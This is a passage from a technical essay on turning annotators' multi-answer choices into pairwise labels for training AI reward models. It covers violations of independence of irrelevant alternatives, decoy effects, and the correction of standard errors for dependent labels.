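The experiment did not use converted pairs, so it does not show whether conversion would have avoided the problem. The authors suggest in their closing remarks that converting such choices into pairs "could offer more robust results", but warn that it may have other flaws.

In this case it would not have helped. Out of 100 queries with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the annotators pick GPT-3.5's answer about 30 times. Each of those choices produces three labels that put GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which makes about 90. Each of the other 70 or so choices produces one label that puts GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 and two that compare GPT-4's answers with each other. The labels between the two models therefore favour GPT-3.5 by about 90 to 70.

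The softmax loss leads to the same odds. The weights that minimize it give GPT-3.5's answer 30% of the choices and each of GPT-4's answers a third of the remaining 70%, or 23.3%, which is again a ratio of 9 to 7. The two methods agree whenever everyone chooses from the same fixed set and each answer has its own score, because both then set the weights in proportion to the number of times people picked each answer. In the example with two similar answers, both give B a weight of 4 and A a weight of 3.

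Replacing the pairwise loss with the softmax loss therefore does not cure this failure. Both losses assume IIA, and the data violate it.

A different noise distribution would not solve the problem either. McFadden considers all models that predict choices from one average score per option and ignore how similar the options are. Any such model must rank the options in the same order whatever else is on offer. In the example with A, A2 and B, people choose A more often than B when they see only those two answers, but B more often than A when A2 is added. No single set of scores can produce both results, whatever formula turns them into probabilities.

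A model that fits both has to represent what the answers have in common. Gul and colleagues propose one in which a person first chooses an attribute by the Luce formula and then chooses among the options that have it. If the attribute that A and A2 share has weight 3 and B's attribute has weight 2, the model predicts a 60 to 40 split between A and B, and 30, 30 and 40 percent for A, A2 and B when all three are offered. The attributes are hard to identify. They depend on what the chooser cares about, so the analyst has to infer them from choices. Some travellers may care about the colour of a bus, for example, and for them a red bus and a yellow bus are not duplicates. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) offers a more general framework that trains language models on choices and rankings and can use choice models other than Luce's.

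### How much the evidence supports

The arithmetic holds if people choose as assumed, but the experiment is weak evidence that they do. The researchers simulated the annotators and gave them two opposing instructions, which built a sharp division of tastes into the data. Real annotators may have milder and more varied preferences. The researchers say that other prompts gave similar results, but they present only one. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn the wrong order from choices like these, but not how often people make such choices.

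The size of the bias also depends heavily on the mix of answers. With two answers from GPT-4 instead of three, 100 choices would produce 70 labels for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 and 60 the other way. The order would be right, but the odds would be 7 to 6 instead of 7 to 3. With two answers from each model, the labels would split 140 to 60, which is the correct 7 to 3. So a developer who knew the relevant types of answer could avoid the bias by showing equal numbers of each. The Community Alignment dataset comes closer to this because its answers came from a model prompted to express different values, whereas four answers sampled independently from one model are more likely to contain near-copies.

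There seems to be no published replication of the experiment, but later work addresses the same problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes the objection to duplicates as a requirement that adding a copy of an existing answer leave the learned reward function unchanged. This is stricter than the corresponding rule in voting theory, which applies only to the winner. Labels converted from k-way choices fail even that weaker rule, because adding A2 moves B from second place to first.

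Direct comparisons have a related weakness, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts red on top. Yet three of the five prefer blue to red, so blue would come first without green. In the paper's experiments with synthetic preferences, adding a third option changed the trained model's answer.

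This violates IIA in a different sense, from voting theory, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. The conversion does better here. If the same five people each picked a favourite from the three colours, three would choose blue and two red, so the converted labels would favour blue over red by 3 to 2.

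## Do people's choices satisfy the assumption?

The reversals described so far follow from assumptions about how people choose. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have tested such assumptions since at least the 1960s and have found many cases in which an extra option changes the odds between two others. The change is sometimes too small to measure and sometimes more than doubles the odds. Most of these experiments used products, gambles, journeys or pictures, so applying their results to AI answers takes some judgement.

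### Why fixed rankings are not enough

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an online note, uses an old joke in which Groucho orders steak, learns that the restaurant also has fish, and switches to chicken. It points out that even a population of perfectly rational diners can violate IIA as choice models define it.

A diner with a fixed ranking of the dishes would never switch like Groucho, because the best dish on a long menu is also the best on any shorter menu that includes it. If every annotator had a fixed ranking of the answers, each converted label would correctly predict what that annotator would choose from the pair. The odds across all annotators could still be wrong. Tomkins, in *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, gives an example with three groups of people:

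| Share of people | Ranking | Pick from A and B | Pick from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | B, C, A | B | B |
| 25% | A, C, B | A | A |
| 25% | C, A, B | A | C |

People split evenly between A and B when they see only those two. When they can also choose C, B gets 50% of the choices and A gets 25%, so B beats A by 2 to 1 in the converted labels. Everyone in this population has consistent preferences and is never indifferent between two options.

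The conversion also requires that the person read every answer and that an answer's position on the screen not affect the choice. People don't have to make the same choice every time, as long as IIA holds. For example, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, someone who follows the Luce model and sees the same four answers twice will pick the same one both times with a probability of only 0.34, and the conversion is still valid.

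### Similar options and decoys

Experiments support Debreu's point that similar options take choices from each other. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites work that found the effect both in individuals' choices (Rumelhart and Greeno, 1971) and in totals over many people (Huber and Sewall, 1978). Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of "elimination by aspects" explains the effect by proposing that a person picks one attribute at a time and discards every option that lacks it, so options with the same attributes tend to be kept or discarded together.

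Tversky's theory and the Luce model both imply *regularity*, which means that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. Huber and colleagues tried to produce violations of this rule by asking 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two attributes. Every category had a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one attribute. Some students also saw a decoy that was worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Among the beers, for example, the target was 80 cents cheaper and the competitor scored 20 points higher for quality. One decoy scored 10 points below the target for quality and was no cheaper.

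For one of the cars, 44% of students preferred the target to the competitor without a decoy, and 66% did with one. The odds of preferring the target therefore rose from 0.8 to 1.9. The decoy may have widened the range of quality, making the competitor's advantage look smaller. It may also have helped by being easy for the target to beat, if people compare options in pairs and count the wins.

The effect was much weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to students repeating their earlier choices. Students switched between the target and the competitor in 109 of the roughly 550 cases in which they had not picked the decoy. About 63% of those switches went in the direction expected from the decoy effect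 and the rest went the other way, so some of the switching was probably unrelated to the decoy.

Later researchers have disputed how widely the decoy effect applies. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it depends on describing options with numbers. They ran 19 studies with products that people could taste, see or recognise, such as drinks, fruit and hotel rooms, and found no reliable case in which a decoy helped the target. They then tested their explanation with gambles. A decoy raised the share choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28% when the chance of winning appeared as a number, but the shares were 24% and 26% when it appeared as the shaded part of a wheel.

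*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) similarly reports that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 product classes, gave reliable results, and that verbal or pictorial descriptions made the effect considerably smaller. By contrast, *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games* describes the effect as substantial and says that it also occurs in real purchases, in shops and online.

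A decoy can change the odds of choosing the target over the competitor without helping the target, so these results do not show whether IIA holds. The table lists four of the 19 studies by Frederick and colleagues. The last column, added here, gives the share of converted labels comparing the two options that would favour the target.

| Product | Target picked, no decoy | Target picked, with decoy | Decoy picked | Target's share of labels against competitor |
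|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit (orange or apple) | 62% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| Hotel rooms | 70% | 67% | 13% | 77% |
| Grape or cherry drink (grape as target) | 53% | 39% | 6% | 41% |
| Bottled water | 70% | 52% | 2% | 53% |

Under IIA, the last column should match the first column of percentages. It does for the fruit, but for the bottled water the odds fall from 2.3 to about 1.1. The decoy, a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water, seems to have put people off the other spring water. The same calculation gives a shift of less than eight percentage points in 16 of the 19 studies, and most of those shifts are small enough to be due to chance.

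AI answers are probably more like these products than like the pairs of numbers in the older experiments, because people judge answers by reading them. That makes a strong decoy effect less likely, though showing a garbled version of an answer beside the original might still make people more likely to choose the original, or less likely if they associate the two.

People can also favour an option because it lies in the middle, which is called the *compromise effect*. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives the example of choosing a medium-priced bottle of wine. If the effect applies to answers, adding a very long answer could make people more likely to choose a medium-length answer over a short one, even if nobody picks the very long one.

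### Preferences that go round in circles

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) mentions experiments in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences like these are *intransitive*, and no set of scores can represent them. If someone with these preferences picks A from all three answers, the conversion produces the label "A over C", even though the same person would choose C if offered only A and C.

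A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example in which a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. In direct comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. But each response is the first choice of a third of the group, so converting three-way choices into pairwise labels produces a tie between every pair of responses.

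Such cycles become almost certain to appear somewhere in the data as the number of responses grows. According to a result cited by Xiao and colleagues, this holds with as few as three annotators. Cycles are much less likely when there are few responses. If three annotators rank three responses and every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18.

When everyone chooses from the same set, the converted labels rank the answers by how often people picked them, possibly with ties. The labels therefore can't show a cycle, even if direct comparisons would.

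### Tests on larger datasets

In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) measured how often people violated IIA in datasets of restaurant clicks, music genre choices and transport choices. In a later talk, Tomkins answered the question of whether IIA holds with "Sometimes yes, sometimes no".

According to *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011), the most common formal test of IIA is the one Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984. An analyst fits a Luce model to all the choices, removes one option and the choices of everyone who picked it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from random error.

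This test works only if the model explains choices through shared features, such as price and travel time. Suppose 1,000 people choose from the same four answers, A to D, and the model gives each answer its own score. Removing D from the data leaves the counts for A, B and C unchanged, so the fits with and without D agree perfectly whether or not IIA holds. A Statistical Horizons post by a writer long suspicious of IIA tests concluded that the tests had a better foundation than the writer expected but were still "problematic in important ways".

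A test that could detect any violation of the assumption would need an impractical amount of data. A violation might appear in only a few of the possible sets of answers, and 20 answers can form more than a million sets. Theorists have proved that any such test needs exponentially more choices as the number of answers grows if its worst-case error rate is to stay low. In practice, researchers therefore test for particular kinds of violation.

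*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* tests IIA against a model in which each option in a set can raise or lower the score of every other option. In simulations with six items, this test wrongly rejected IIA less than 5% of the time, while a test against every possible pattern of choice wrongly rejected it far too often unless the samples were large. The paper also applies its test to surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, with 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 choices of how to go shopping, and rejects IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷.

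That result may have little to do with context effects. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that apparent violations can arise solely because the options available to people depend on their tastes. In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick the dog 75% of the time. Having fish available doesn't change anyone's choice between cats and dogs, but cat people see a fish among the options only a quarter of the time, while dog people see one three-quarters of the time. In the pooled data, people pick the dog 50% of the time without a fish and 70% of the time with one, so the fish seems to make dogs more attractive.

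When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for travellers' characteristics in the San Francisco data, adding context effects no longer improved the fit significantly. In hotel booking data, context effects remained significant after similar adjustments. Some large datasets may therefore violate IIA because of how people ended up with particular options to choose from, and others because the presence of one option changes how people choose among the rest.

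Random assignment avoids this confusion. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) used it in an experiment that closely resembles the conversion from larger sets to smaller ones, reported in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*. They showed people a picture of a food and asked which of several other foods was most similar to it. For each of 100 target foods, they drew four options at random and wrote five questions, one with all four options and four that each left out one option. Each question received about 30 responses.

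IIA failed here too, with a combined p-value of 0.00002 on a standard goodness-of-fit test and 0.0056 on a Bayesian one. To measure the size of the violations, Corrêa and colleagues fitted a model in which each option's score shifts by a random amount whenever the set changes. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 1.6 for the scores. For two options, shifts of that size would typically move a 60% preference to about 53% or 67%. Fitting the same model to simulated data with no violations gave a standard deviation of 0.05.

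The researchers also designed a separate set of questions to provoke violations, and the shifts there were equally large relative to the scores. In one question, adding a strawberry made people more likely to choose a kiwi over a raspberry, while adding a pear had the opposite effect. The researchers then checked whether a mixture of different groups could explain the violations. After they removed one unusual participant, the data were compatible with a single population, although the test could have missed modest differences.

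Corrêa and colleagues warn that their results make it risky to collect choices from large sets and break them into smaller comparisons. However, the people in their experiment judged similarity, not preference. The typical shift they measured is also much smaller than the one in the example with two similar answers, where the odds between A and B fell by half.

### Choices among AI answers

AI answers differ from foods and journeys in ways that could matter. They take longer to read, and several answers from one model may be almost the same. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive when the task is complex. Lambert adds that every interface shapes the preferences it records. These are good reasons to doubt the assumption, but they don't show how far the odds move when an annotator sees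 four answers instead of two. The Oppenheimer experiment doesn't show this either, because it used GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

Agreement between annotators is easier to find in published work, but it is a poor test of IIA. In the example where people split 30, 30 and 40 among A, A2 and B, two people choosing independently agree 34% of the time, and they would agree equally often under a Luce model with those shares. In a direct comparison of A and B, the true split is 60 to 40, while the Luce model predicts 43 to 57 from the three-way choice. These splits rank the answers in opposite orders but give almost the same agreement rates, 52% and 51%.

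The order of the answers on the screen may also affect choices. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, so A should beat B 67% of the time, but a person doubles the weight of whichever answer comes first. If B always comes first, A wins only 50% of the time, both in direct comparisons with B and in the converted labels between them, so comparing the two formats would not reveal the error. The developer can largely prevent it by shuffling the answers, in which case A wins 65% of the direct comparisons and 66% of the converted labels.

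Skipping answers causes larger errors, and shuffling does not correct them. Economists call the options a person actually considers the *consideration set*, which may be smaller than the set on offer. Suppose a person reads only two of the four answers, chosen at random, and picks between them by the Luce model. A then wins 38% of the choices and B wins 28%, so the converted labels favour A over B 58% of the time instead of 67%. The preference looks weaker because some labels compare an answer the person read with one they skipped. If people mostly skip long answers, those answers will also get scores that are too low.

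Some conversational datasets also have the problem that Tomlinson and colleagues describe. In PRISM, the choice sets in later turns depend on which model the person preferred in the first turn, and therefore on the person's tastes. A developer who pools these choice sets could mistake a difference between people for an effect of the other answers, or overlook a real effect.

### A direct check

A developer can't check the assumption from four-way choices alone. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* gives an example in which people pick three options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. If IIA holds, the favourite wins 89% of its direct comparisons with either of the others. Without IIA, the same percentages are compatible with any result in a direct comparison.

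To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the developer needs choices from both pairs and larger sets. For two answers to the same prompt, A and B, the developer can randomly assign annotators to see either A and B alone or a larger set that contains them, then exclude anyone in the larger-set group who picks another answer. IIA predicts that A will win the same share of the remaining choices as it wins in the direct comparisons.

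In the example with two similar answers, A's share falls from 60% to 43%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p to q at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many usable choices:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With p = 0.60 and q = 0.43, n is about 130. Only 70% of the three-way choices in that example go to A or B, so the group that sees three answers needs about 190 people, and the whole check needs about 320. Smaller shifts require much larger samples. Detecting a fall from 60% to 53%, which would be typical in the food experiment, requires nearly 800 usable choices in each group.

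These numbers are for one pair of answers to one prompt. To test a whole dataset, a developer should spread the choices over many prompts, but adding up the wins across prompts can make IIA appear to fail when it holds. Suppose IIA holds on two prompts, and A beats B in 90% of direct comparisons on the first and 30% on the second, for an average of 60%. In the larger sets, either A or B is chosen 90% of the time on the first prompt and 30% of the time on the second. The first prompt then supplies three times as many wins for A or B as the second, and A's share of the combined wins is 75% instead of 60%. The developer should compare the odds within each prompt before combining the results.

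It also matters which answer the developer labels A, because shifts in opposite directions will cancel out if the labels are random for each prompt. To test for the similarity effect, A can be the answer that has a near-copy in the larger set, and B an answer that does not. Adding a near-copy of B instead should then move the odds the other way. A developer who isn't testing for a particular effect can combine a goodness-of-fit statistic from each prompt, as Corrêa and colleagues do, which counts shifts in either direction.

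Asking each annotator to make both choices would require fewer people. *Survey Statistics* (2026), from Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, notes that voters in two-round elections do this, choosing first from all the candidates and then from the two in the runoff. But annotators who remember their first choice may repeat it. The decoy experiment with students suggests that even a two-week gap may not prevent this, so using separate groups gives a cleaner test.

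## Do the k-1 labels count as k-1 independent observations?

The k-1 labels do not count as k-1 independent observations. If people choose by the Luce model, treating the labels as independent still produces estimates that approach the right scores as the data grow, but it understates their uncertainty.

One choice determines all k-1 labels, so they are not independent observations. When everyone chooses from the same four answers, "A over B" always appears with "A over C" and "A over D". In three separate direct comparisons, A could beat B and lose to C.

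### Why the scores survive and the error bars do not

The total pairwise loss on converted labels is an example of *composite likelihood*, an idea that *Aspects of likelihood inference* (2013) traces to a 1988 paper by Lindsay. *Weighted composite likelihood for linear mixed models in complex samples* (2023) defines it as a product of likelihoods that need not be independent. Statisticians use it when the full likelihood is hard to compute, for example with extreme values recorded at many neighbouring sites. In the conversion, each term is the probability that a particular answer won, given that either it or one specific rival did.

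The earlier proof of consistency relied on average slopes, which add up whether or not the terms are independent. Variances add up only when the terms are uncorrelated. If several terms tend to push a score in the same direction at once, the variance of their sum is larger than the sum of their variances.

The correct variance depends on two quantities, which *Prepivoting composite score statistics by weighted bootstrap iteration* (2013) calls H and J. H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the true scores, and J measures how much its slope there varies from one choice to the next. With many scores, H and J are matrices and the variance per choice is:

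V = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

This is the *sandwich variance*. With a single unknown score, it is J/H². For a genuine likelihood, J equals H, so the formula reduces to 1/H, the variance ordinary software reports. Han and Xu point out that this equality fails for pairs taken from a ranking. It also fails for the labels from a single pick.

### What one choice is worth when the answers are equally good

The size of the error is easiest to calculate when all k answers have the same score. The derivation below is not from a published source, and it assumes that people follow the Luce model and that separate choices are independent.

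When all scores are equal, the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 1/2, so each converted label adds 1/2 to the slope for the winner's score and −1/2 to the slope for the loser's. Together, the k-1 labels give the winner a slope of (k-1)/2 and each loser a slope of −1/2. The softmax loss for the same choice gives the winner a slope of (k-1)/k and each loser a slope of −1/k. The pairwise slope is therefore k/2 times the softmax slope for every answer.

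The conversion here multiplies the objective by k/2, which does not move its peak, so the estimate loses no precision. But H also becomes k/2 times as large, and the software counts the extra curvature as extra evidence, so the variance it reports is too small by a factor of k/2. The sandwich formula still gives the correct variance because J grows by a factor of (k/2)², which cancels the change in H.

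Treating the k-1 labels as independent makes the pairwise fit look more precise than it is. Suppose 1,000 people choose among four answers and pick each one 250 times. The 500 labels between A and B give an estimate of the difference in their scores with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(4/500), or 0.089. But the pairwise fit also compares A with B indirectly, through C and through D. If all the labels were independent, these indirect comparisons would together provide as much evidence as the direct labels, and the standard error would fall to 0.063.

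The indirect routes in fact hold no new evidence. Write n_A for the number of times people picked A, and so on. The route through C estimates the difference between A and B as:

log(n_A / n_C) + log(n_C / n_B) = log(n_A / n_B)

The picks of C cancel, which leaves exactly the same estimate as the direct labels, so the correct standard error is still 0.089. A choice set of k answers has k-2 such routes, and each seems to add half as much evidence as the direct labels. The apparent total is 1 + (k-2)/2 times the evidence in the direct labels, which is k/2 again.

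With real direct comparisons, the indirect routes do help. If people make 1,500 of them, 250 for each of the six pairs, the comparisons between A and B alone give a standard error of 0.126, and the routes through C and D reduce it to 0.089. A thousand four-way choices are therefore as informative as 1,500 direct comparisons. For any k, the effective number of comparisons in one choice is:

(k-1) ÷ (k/2) = 2(k-1)/k

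| Answers in the choice set | Converted labels | Effective number of comparisons | Factor by which the standard error is too small | True coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 9 | 8 | 1.78 | 2.12 | 64% |

With equal scores, the effective number of observations stays below 2, however many answers the person sees. The same k/2 factor applies to a reward model that computes scores from shared features, if every choice set has k answers and the scores within each set are nearly equal.

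Treating the k-1 labels as independent also makes significance tests reject too often. *Composite Likelihood Inference by Nonparametric Saddlepoint Tests* (2013) notes that the usual likelihood-ratio test needs an adjustment when the likelihood is built from pairs. With four equally good answers, an unadjusted test at the 5% level would falsely show a difference about 27% of the time. Dividing the test statistic by k/2 corrects this when the scores are equal.

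The effective number also affects Ziegler and colleagues' argument that showing four options spreads the effort of reading the prompt. Suppose that reading a prompt takes as long as reading r answers, and that deciding takes no extra time. Measured in the time it takes to read one answer, a k-way choice takes r + k, while the direct comparisons that would replace it take r + 2 each. The k-way choice is faster only if r is greater than k-2. Four-way choices therefore save time if the prompt takes more than twice as long to read as an answer, and nine-way choices only if it takes more than seven times as long.

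### An upper limit in bits

Information theory gives a separate limit on the information in one choice, which does not depend on the Luce model or on equal scores. A choice among four answers has four possible outcomes, so it can provide at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while three independent yes-or-no results can provide up to 3 bits. With nine answers, the limit is about 3.2 bits, compared with 8 bits for eight independent results.

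An uneven choice holds less information than an even one. With the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the outcome holds 1.75 bits, because A wins half the time, which makes the outcome more predictable. Some of those bits reflect momentary noise in the person's judgment and give no information about the scores. This is why the limit keeps rising as the choice set grows, while the effective number of comparisons stays below 2.

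### When the scores differ

When the scores are unequal, the error in the reported precision varies from pair to pair. For 1,000 choices among answers with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correct variance for the difference between two scores is 1/n_i + 1/n_j, where n_i and n_j are how many times each answer was picked.

| Pair | Correct standard error | Reported standard error | True coverage of a "95%" interval | Effective number of comparisons |
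|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.076 | 0.060 | 88% | 2.3 |
| C and D | 0.122 | 0.078 | 79% | 0.95 |

The last column gives how many direct comparisons per choice, spread evenly over the six pairs, would estimate the difference equally well. For the strongest answers, a choice can be worth more than two comparisons, because people pick one of those answers most of the time. For C and D, it is worth slightly less than one comparison.

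The pairwise fit still gives the same estimates as the softmax fit in this example, because everyone chooses from the same set. The two fits can differ when answers appear in several different choice sets, or when a reward model links the scores of different answers. In those cases, if the Luce model holds, the softmax fit is at least as precise in large samples, although suitable weights on the pairs can reduce the difference in precision.

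Under the Luce model, the correct variance is at most k-1 times the reported one, because the labels from one choice cannot be more alike than exact copies. A developer who no longer knows which labels came from the same choice can multiply every standard error by √(k-1), or 1.73 for four-way choices. This correction is usually larger than necessary, but it is safe if separate choices are independent.

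Published work covers more general designs, mostly by fitting the picks directly. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) claims to be the first to derive the large-sample distribution of the maximum-likelihood scores when analysts see only the winner of each choice. It studies choice sets of one size, and its method for ranking the items requires people to compare the same set repeatedly. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) removes both restrictions, so the sets can differ in size and need not repeat. It stores each choice as a winner together with its choice set.

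Han and Xu give a formula for the standard error of an answer's score when the scores are fitted to picks. It is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all the choice sets that contain the answer, where p is the chance that people pick the answer from a given set. If that chance is 25% in each of 100 sets, the standard error is about 0.23. The formula assumes a large pool in which any two answers seldom appear together, so it does not apply to four answers that always share a choice set.

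Their results for pairs concern full rankings split into all possible pairs, not the k-1 labels from one pick. The dependence is between labels that share an answer, so the corrected variance requires only the probabilities of orders among two or three answers. In simulations with 200 items and choice sets of three to six, the average standard error was 0.131 for the pairs and 0.124 for the full ranking likelihood. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score 95% of the time. Computing the standard errors took about one second for the pairs and 48 seconds for the full likelihood.

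Fitting only the top choice in the same simulations gave a standard error of 0.220. Pairs therefore performed well in this experiment because they came from whole rankings, and a developer with only single picks should not expect the same performance. Even with rankings, the uncorrected variance is too small. For equally good answers, the calculation used above shows that it is too small by a factor of (k+1)/3, which is 1.67 for four answers and 3.33 for nine.

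### Pairs with no answer in common

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use Hunter's result that comparisons from one ranking are independent if the ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model and the pairs are *disjoint*, meaning they have no answer in common. For example, the order of A and B is independent of the order of C and D. A ranking of k answers therefore yields k/2 independent comparisons, rounded down.

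The timers described earlier explain why. A ranking lists the answers in the order their timers ring. The order of A and B depends only on their two timers, and the order of C and D only on the other two, so the two results are independent because all four timers are. But A's timer affects its results against both B and C. If it rings early, A probably beats both. With equal weights, A ranks above both B and C one-third of the time, compared with one-quarter if the two results were independent.

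Every label from a single choice includes the winner, so any two of them share an answer. Keeping one label at random from each choice gives independent labels and correct standard errors, but when scores are equal it discards a third of the evidence in a four-way choice and 44% in a nine-way choice.

The independence of disjoint pairs also depends on the model. Under Plackett-Luce, someone who ranks five copies of A and five copies of B in one list supplies five independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would judge the copies independently, and suggest that the benefit may be an artifact of the model. A milder form of this problem could arise with distinct answers. If A and C are both long, a person who wants a long answer that day is more likely to prefer both A to B and C to D, so the two comparisons are likely to be correlated.

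### Correcting the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to fit the model to the original choices with the softmax loss. Each choice then contributes one term to the likelihood, and the ordinary standard errors are correct if the Luce model holds and separate choices are independent.

A developer who needs to keep the pairwise fit can calculate the sandwich variance by choice. The program adds up the slopes from each choice's k-1 labels, then measures how much these sums vary across choices. Statistical packages offer this as *cluster-robust* standard errors and require only a column that identifies which choice each label came from.

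Another option is to bootstrap whole choices. The program draws choices at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original dataset, and keeps all the labels from each one. It then refits the scores. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of each score across the refits is used as its standard error. Drawing individual labels instead would again treat them as independent.

The same principle works for comparing two groups of people. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) test whether two groups rank items differently. They split the rankings into pairs and measure how far apart the groups are, then repeatedly shuffle people's rankings between the groups to see how large a difference arises by chance. Because they shuffle whole rankings, they could prove that the false-positive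 rate stays at or below the chosen level even if the pairs are dependent. In 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, they found differences by age, sex and region.

Choices by one annotator may also be correlated, because that person has the same tastes each time. If each annotator makes m choices and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of an average rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard result from survey statistics. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices. With m = 67, a correlation of only 0.05 would multiply the variance by 4.3, more than the factor of 2 from converting four-way choices.

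Fitting the softmax loss does not solve this problem. The developer should cluster by annotator, which also accounts for correlation among the labels within each choice because every choice belongs to one annotator. If many annotators also answer the same prompts, choices about one prompt may be correlated too. A common method then adds the variance estimates clustered by annotator and by prompt, and subtracts the estimate clustered by annotator-prompt pair, which would otherwise be counted twice.

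In another experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether 2,017 direct comparisons differed from 1,671 derived from ratings, and concluded that they did (p = 0.003). The data came from six tasks with 100 workers each, or about six comparisons per worker. The test shuffled individual comparisons, so the p-value may be too small if each worker's judgements were correlated.

A result can remain significant after its standard error is corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an agreeability gap of 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment. Treating all 32,891 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.30 points. If the labels from each choice were exact copies, the standard error would be 0.52 points, and the gap would still be nearly three standard errors from zero. Correlation within annotators could increase the standard error further, but the gap would lose significance at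 the 5% level only if the true variance were more than six times the uncorrected figure.

Reliable standard errors for scores do not guarantee reliable ranks. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, explain that ranks are whole numbers, so the usual normal approximation does not apply to them, and the ordinary bootstrap can fail when scores are close. Their method simulates the random noise in the model and collects the rankings compatible with the data. None of these corrections removes the bias from choices that violate IIA.

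### Keeping related labels on one side of a split

Dependence also affects test data. Suppose a developer converts four-way choices into pairwise labels and puts a random 10% of the labels in the test set. For any test label, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two labels from the same choice is in the training set. A reward model that memorised the winners in the training set could then predict almost every test label correctly, even if all the answers were equally good and nobody could predict a new person's choice better than a coin toss.

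All the pairs from one prompt should go on the same side of the train-test split. If the data is split by choice instead, and several people judged the same answers, the test answers may also appear in the training data. A conversation with several turns should also stay together, because the text before a later turn usually includes the answer the person chose earlier. A reward model trained on the later turn could learn from that text which answer the person chose in the earlier turn.

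## Which pairs should be kept, and how should they be weighted?

A developer may want to keep only some of the converted labels. For example, keeping one pair from each four-way choice means dropping two of its three labels. If people choose by the Luce model, dropping labels at random is safe, but selecting them by the quality of the rejected answer is not. Developers who keep all the labels still have to decide how to weight them when choice sets differ in size.

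### The rule for selecting pairs

In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) identify every selection of position pairs that gives a consistent estimator under the Plackett-Luce model. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) restate the result as a rule. If an analyst pairs the answer at some position with any lower-ranked answer, the analyst must pair it with every lower-ranked answer. Khetan and Oh weight all the pairs in such a group equally.

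For the ranking A, B, C, D, the analyst can keep A's three wins, B's two wins, C's win over D, or any combination of these groups, but can't keep A over B and drop A over C. A single pick shows only which answer came first, so it supplies one group, the k-1 converted labels.

The rule follows from Azari Soufiani and colleagues' condition that the odds in the recorded labels must equal the ratio of the two weights. Under Luce choice, i and j already win in that ratio. Dropping labels preserves the ratio only if the developer is as likely to keep the pair when i wins as when j wins.

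Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, show that a pair's weight may depend on which two answers it contains, as long as the weight is the same whichever answer won and the weighted pairs still link all the answers. A developer could therefore drop every pair whose answers differ greatly in length, or double the weight of every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. However, dropping only the pairs in which the longer answer won would bias the scores.

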